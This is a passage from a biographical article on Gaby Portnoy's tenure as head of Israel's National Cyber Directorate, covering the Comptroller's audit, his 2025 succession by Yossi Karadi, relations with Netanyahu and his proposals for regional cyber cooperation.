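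The ministries were responsible for other gaps. Their eight cyber units guide thousands of organisations in fields such as health and energy, and some of the units were seriously weak. The INCD had helped to pay for them until 2019, but the Finance Ministry's budget department held that ministries should now fund them by setting priorities within their own budgets.

The Comptroller's findings also reflect badly on the cabinet and the prime ministers. In the decade before the war and up to June 2025, the security cabinet held only one discussion devoted to cyber threats, in 2018. No prime minister or cabinet member took part in the national exercises of 2018, 2024 or 2025. The Comptroller also blamed the Prime Minister's Office for failing to complete the cyber law for more than a decade. The INCD replied that it had been in constant touch with the political leadership, including through a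 weekly written report to the prime minister's military secretary.

The sharpest dispute was over a questionnaire that the Comptroller sent to 21 important organisations, including ministries, universities and local authorities. Before the war, 18 of them (86%) had gaps in their analysis of threats and risks, and 20 (95%) had at least one gap in their plans for handling an incident. At eight, the chief executive lacked the information needed to prepare for an incident. These organisations are responsible for their own defences, so the gaps are primarily their responsibility, and the INCD's only as their adviser or regulator.

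The INCD, under Karadi, replied in January 2026 that national cyber defence did need significant improvement but that this part of the audit could mislead. It said that the 21 bodies were not a representative sample, that they were subject to different rules, and that the Comptroller had ignored "compensating controls", which are safeguards that make up for a missing one. The Comptroller acknowledges in the audit that the sample is not representative, so its percentages should not be applied to the whole economy. But the Comptroller rejected the rest of the objection, noting that the INCD had also left out compensating controls in its own 2023 survey of hundreds of essential organisations.

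## Departure in 2025 and succession by Yossi Karadi

Portnoy was director general from February 2022 to February 2025, according to his Cybertech profile, which doesn't give his last day. *Yossi Karadi*, Cybertech's profile of his successor, says Portnoy "recently completed a three-year term", which fits the cabinet's approval of his appointment on 20 February 2022. Portnoy had been out of office for eleven months when the INCD answered the Comptroller in January 2026.

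"Term" may mean that Bennett appointed Portnoy for three years, or the profile may simply be describing how long he served. The post traditionally had no fixed length of service and Unna had held it for four years, so Portnoy could probably have stayed longer. There is no report that he asked for an extension, or that Netanyahu offered or refused one. No source gives a reason for the change or calls it a dismissal or a resignation.

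The INCD published a new national strategy in the month Portnoy left. According to Tel Aviv University's *Israel's Cyber Security Strategy* (2025), it covers 2025 to 2028 and draws on the lessons of the war, including attacks by Iran and Hezbollah on critical infrastructure and their attempts to influence Israeli public opinion. The strategy must have been prepared largely under Portnoy, but carrying it out fell to his successor.

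### The handover

Netanyahu recommended Yossi Karadi, a 49-year-old brigadier general in the reserves. The Prime Minister's Office announced on a Sunday that the cabinet had approved him, as Marks reported in *Yossi Karadi appointed as head of Israel’s National Cyber Directorate*. The date of that Sunday is uncertain, and sources disagree about when Karadi started work.

In an early 2026 interview with Karadi, The Jerusalem Post wrote that he had taken over in March 2025. But Cybertech dates his appointment to May, as does the newspaper's November 2026 article *Israel faces thousands of cyberattacks as Iran turns to AI*.

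The best evidence that Karadi started in May is an interview he gave during the war with Iran, which lasted from 13 to 24 June 2025. Ynetnews' *'The enemy doesn’t rest'* described him as then "just six weeks into the job", so he would have started between about 2 and 13 May. Portnoy's interview in the spring is weaker evidence for May. It came out after 4 April, and The Jerusalem Post called him the "outgoing" chief and did not mention a successor, which would be odd if Karadi had already been in the job for several weeks.

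The article that gives the March date also describes Karadi as coming from "IDF intelligence", which does not match his known career, so it is not the best source on his biography. March may still be when the cabinet approved him, since most of the dates would fit if he then took up the post in May.

If Karadi started in May, the INCD had no permanent head for two to three months, compared with about seven weeks in 2022. It is not known who ran the agency in the meantime. A deputy may have stood in, as Unna's deputy did after Unna left, or Portnoy may have stayed on for a while after his term formally ended. Marks wrote that Portnoy "has served in the role since early 2022", as if he still held it when the cabinet approved Karadi, but this could just be loose wording.

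### Relations with Netanyahu

Bennett appointed Portnoy, but Portnoy served for most of his time in office under Netanyahu, who returned to power in December 2022. The Jerusalem Post noted in a 2025 interview with Portnoy that he and Netanyahu had not had the closest personal relationship.

In its 2026 interview with Karadi, the newspaper reported that Portnoy had rarely met Netanyahu or spoken to him directly, although the head of the INCD formally answers to the prime minister. Relations were "cordial, professional, and effective", but Netanyahu kept Portnoy at a distance, "likely because he was not his pick". Karadi, by contrast, meets Netanyahu semi-regularly and speaks even more often to the prime minister's military secretary. When he needs Netanyahu's backing for something important, he gets it fairly quickly.

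This account is plausible, but the newspaper does not name its sources, and the comparison flatters the man it was interviewing. The reporter is also guessing at the reason for the distance between Portnoy and Netanyahu. Portnoy still credited Netanyahu with pushing the cyber law forward.

Netanyahu may have wanted his own man in the job, but the evidence does not establish that he replaced Portnoy for that reason. He had inherited Portnoy and kept him for more than two years, including sixteen months of war. The newspaper contrasts this with his treatment of the army and Shin Bet chiefs, whom he had also inherited and, in its account, eventually forced out. It also reports that Portnoy "was viewed as very successful", so there is no sign that he was replaced for poor performance.

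Portnoy's praise for Netanyahu also does not show whether he wanted to stay or was glad to go. He could have credited the prime minister with helping one bill in either case. When Portnoy explained why he had not finished the law himself, he did not say that he had run out of time.

### Yossi Karadi

Karadi spent about thirty years in the army, mostly in its C4I (command, control, communications, computers and intelligence) Corps, which provides the army's radio links and computer networks. Its parent directorate is also responsible for defending them against cyberattack. Although "intelligence" is part of its name, the corps is separate from the Military Intelligence Directorate, where Portnoy served.

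He commanded the army's Electronic Warfare Center. Electronic warfare means jamming or deceiving an enemy's radios and radars while protecting one's own. He also ran communications and computing for the Southern Command, which is responsible for the Gaza front, and later headed operations for the whole Cyber and C4I Directorate. Cybertech gives his last post as Chief C4I and Cyber Defense Officer. Marks calls it Chief Signals Officer and dates it from 2021 to 2024, so he held it when the war began.

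Karadi's career looks similar to Portnoy's. Both were brigadier generals with about three decades of service, both had been head of operations in their own branch, and both had a first degree in industrial engineering. Karadi specialised in information systems and has two master's degrees from the University of Haifa, in international relations and national security, while Portnoy has an MBA. Karadi also trained at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and with the US Marine Corps. He had only recently left the army when he was chosen, whereas Portnoy had been out for more than two years when Bennett chose him.

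Portnoy and Karadi differed mainly in their earlier work. Portnoy's best-known command collected and analysed images of other countries, while Karadi's last job included protecting the army's own networks, which is much closer to what the INCD does for civilians.

Marks credited Karadi with over 30 years of "cybersecurity and communications expertise". This probably overstates his cybersecurity experience, since his earlier known posts were in electronic warfare and military communications. In 2025, as in 2022, the prime minister chose a senior military manager over a career cyber specialist, although this time the manager had run cyber defence.

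During the June 2025 war, when Karadi had been director for six weeks, Ynetnews reported that the INCD was using newly deployed AI systems to find patterns, flag anomalies and filter out threats on their own, because it had thousands of possible incidents to examine every day. This is close to what Portnoy had promised when he announced the Cyber Dome, although Ynetnews did not use that name. The systems were probably under development before Portnoy left, since Karadi is unlikely to have started the project himself in so short a time.

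Karadi also inherited the unfinished cyber law, and by June 2025 he was pushing for it in his turn.

Karadi was still director general in late 2026. In the November article he said that no cyberattack had significantly affected life in Israel in three years, extending Portnoy's claim about the first 18 months of the war. On 6 December he said that the internet was no longer secure and that Israel should move as fast as possible to post-quantum encryption, which uses different mathematics from the methods now in general use. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's cyber chief warns internet security at risk* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had found weaknesses in basic cryptography while testing advanced AI hacking tools, and that American authorities had issued similar warnings a few days earlier.

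### Portnoy's proposals on leaving

Portnoy's main proposal in the spring 2025 interview, his first since leaving, was a regional coalition for cyber defence. Several Middle Eastern countries had helped defend Israel against Iran's two missile attacks in 2024, and he wanted them to cooperate as closely against Iranian hackers. He hoped that diplomacy, with American help, would bring in Saudi Arabia.

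Portnoy said the war had not harmed cyber relations with the United States, Germany, Britain or the United Arab Emirates, and that relations with Morocco and Bahrain were progressing. He acknowledged that relations with some other countries, such as Saudi Arabia, might have slowed.

He also recalled asking foreign colleagues at a virtual conference of 60 countries on 1 November 2023 for ten minutes to speak about what the Hamas attack had done to Israelis, including members of his own staff who had lost relatives. "They got the message," he said. He wanted to build a "cyber dome for them" as well, and to link the domes of the world's democracies. He did not explain how this group of democracies would fit together with the regional coalition, whose likely members are mostly monarchies.

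The regional plan faces political difficulty. The Jerusalem Post reported that by early 2026 Saudi Arabia was further than it had been for years from joining the Abraham Accords, the agreements that established Israel's relations with the UAE and Bahrain. The UAE and Bahrain had repeatedly criticised Israel in public. Karadi maintained that cyber cooperation was "not dependent on headlines" and that all the relevant countries were still working with Israel. If so, quiet cooperation can survive a bad political climate. Arab governments would find it harder to join the open alliance that Portnoy had in mind, and no reports indicate that one has formed.

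Portnoy could point to more concrete results from an anti-cybercrime project with the UAE, a platform on which countries share information. He said that 33 countries were actively sharing, up from 13 a year earlier, and that the number of passive participants had grown from 40 to 70. His figures measure membership, not how much useful information the members exchange or whether it has stopped any attacks.

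The platform had begun as a White House initiative under President Biden, and its future looked uncertain once the Trump administration began cutting cyber and foreign affairs staff. Portnoy said that Israel and the UAE "eventually took ownership of the initiative" and were still developing it.

The American cuts worried Portnoy more generally. On 4 April 2025, Trump had dismissed General Timothy Haugh, who headed both the National Security Agency and the military's Cyber Command. The administration had also proposed cutting at least $500 million from the roughly $3 billion budget of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which does work similar to the INCD's. "It hurts everyone," Portnoy said. The large-scale firings at the FBI also worried him, and he urged the US government to rebuild what it was losing. But he called Haugh's successor, William Hartman, "very qualified".

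Portnoy thought private companies could make up for some of the loss, because firms such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and CrowdStrike could see attacks all over the world and sometimes had as much influence as states. He had a reasonable point about information, but relying on a few companies has its own risks, as he knew from the CrowdStrike crash the previous summer. Karadi, who as a serving official had more reason than Portnoy to be tactful, later denied that the American cuts had disturbed cooperation and called it "still excellent".

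Portnoy was less alarmed about China. He saw no sign that it would risk a direct conflict with Israel, even in cyberspace, and doubted that Western attempts to shut out its companies would work. He argued that banning Chinese electric cars for fear of hidden access would not remove the risk, because Tesla and Volvo also make cars in China. He did want less Chinese involvement in critical infrastructure, and was glad that the defence ministry had kept China out of a tender for a Jerusalem light rail line.

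In September 2024, Israel blew up thousands of pagers that it had secretly supplied to Hezbollah. Portnoy said in the interview that he had known of the plans from his work in military intelligence, long before he joined the INCD. He had left the army in 2019, so he must have learned of them roughly five years before the attack, if not earlier. This is a rare public link between him and a specific operation, though he did not say he had worked on it. He brought up the attack to warn that an enemy might one day find a way to do something similar to Israel.

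### Since leaving office

The newspaper expected Portnoy to move on to something "slightly less constantly 'operational'", but did not say what. He has continued to appear at conferences, and both Cybertech and the website TLV Sparks describe him as the INCD's former director general. His Cybertech profile lists no later job, and no company or public body is known to have appointed him since.
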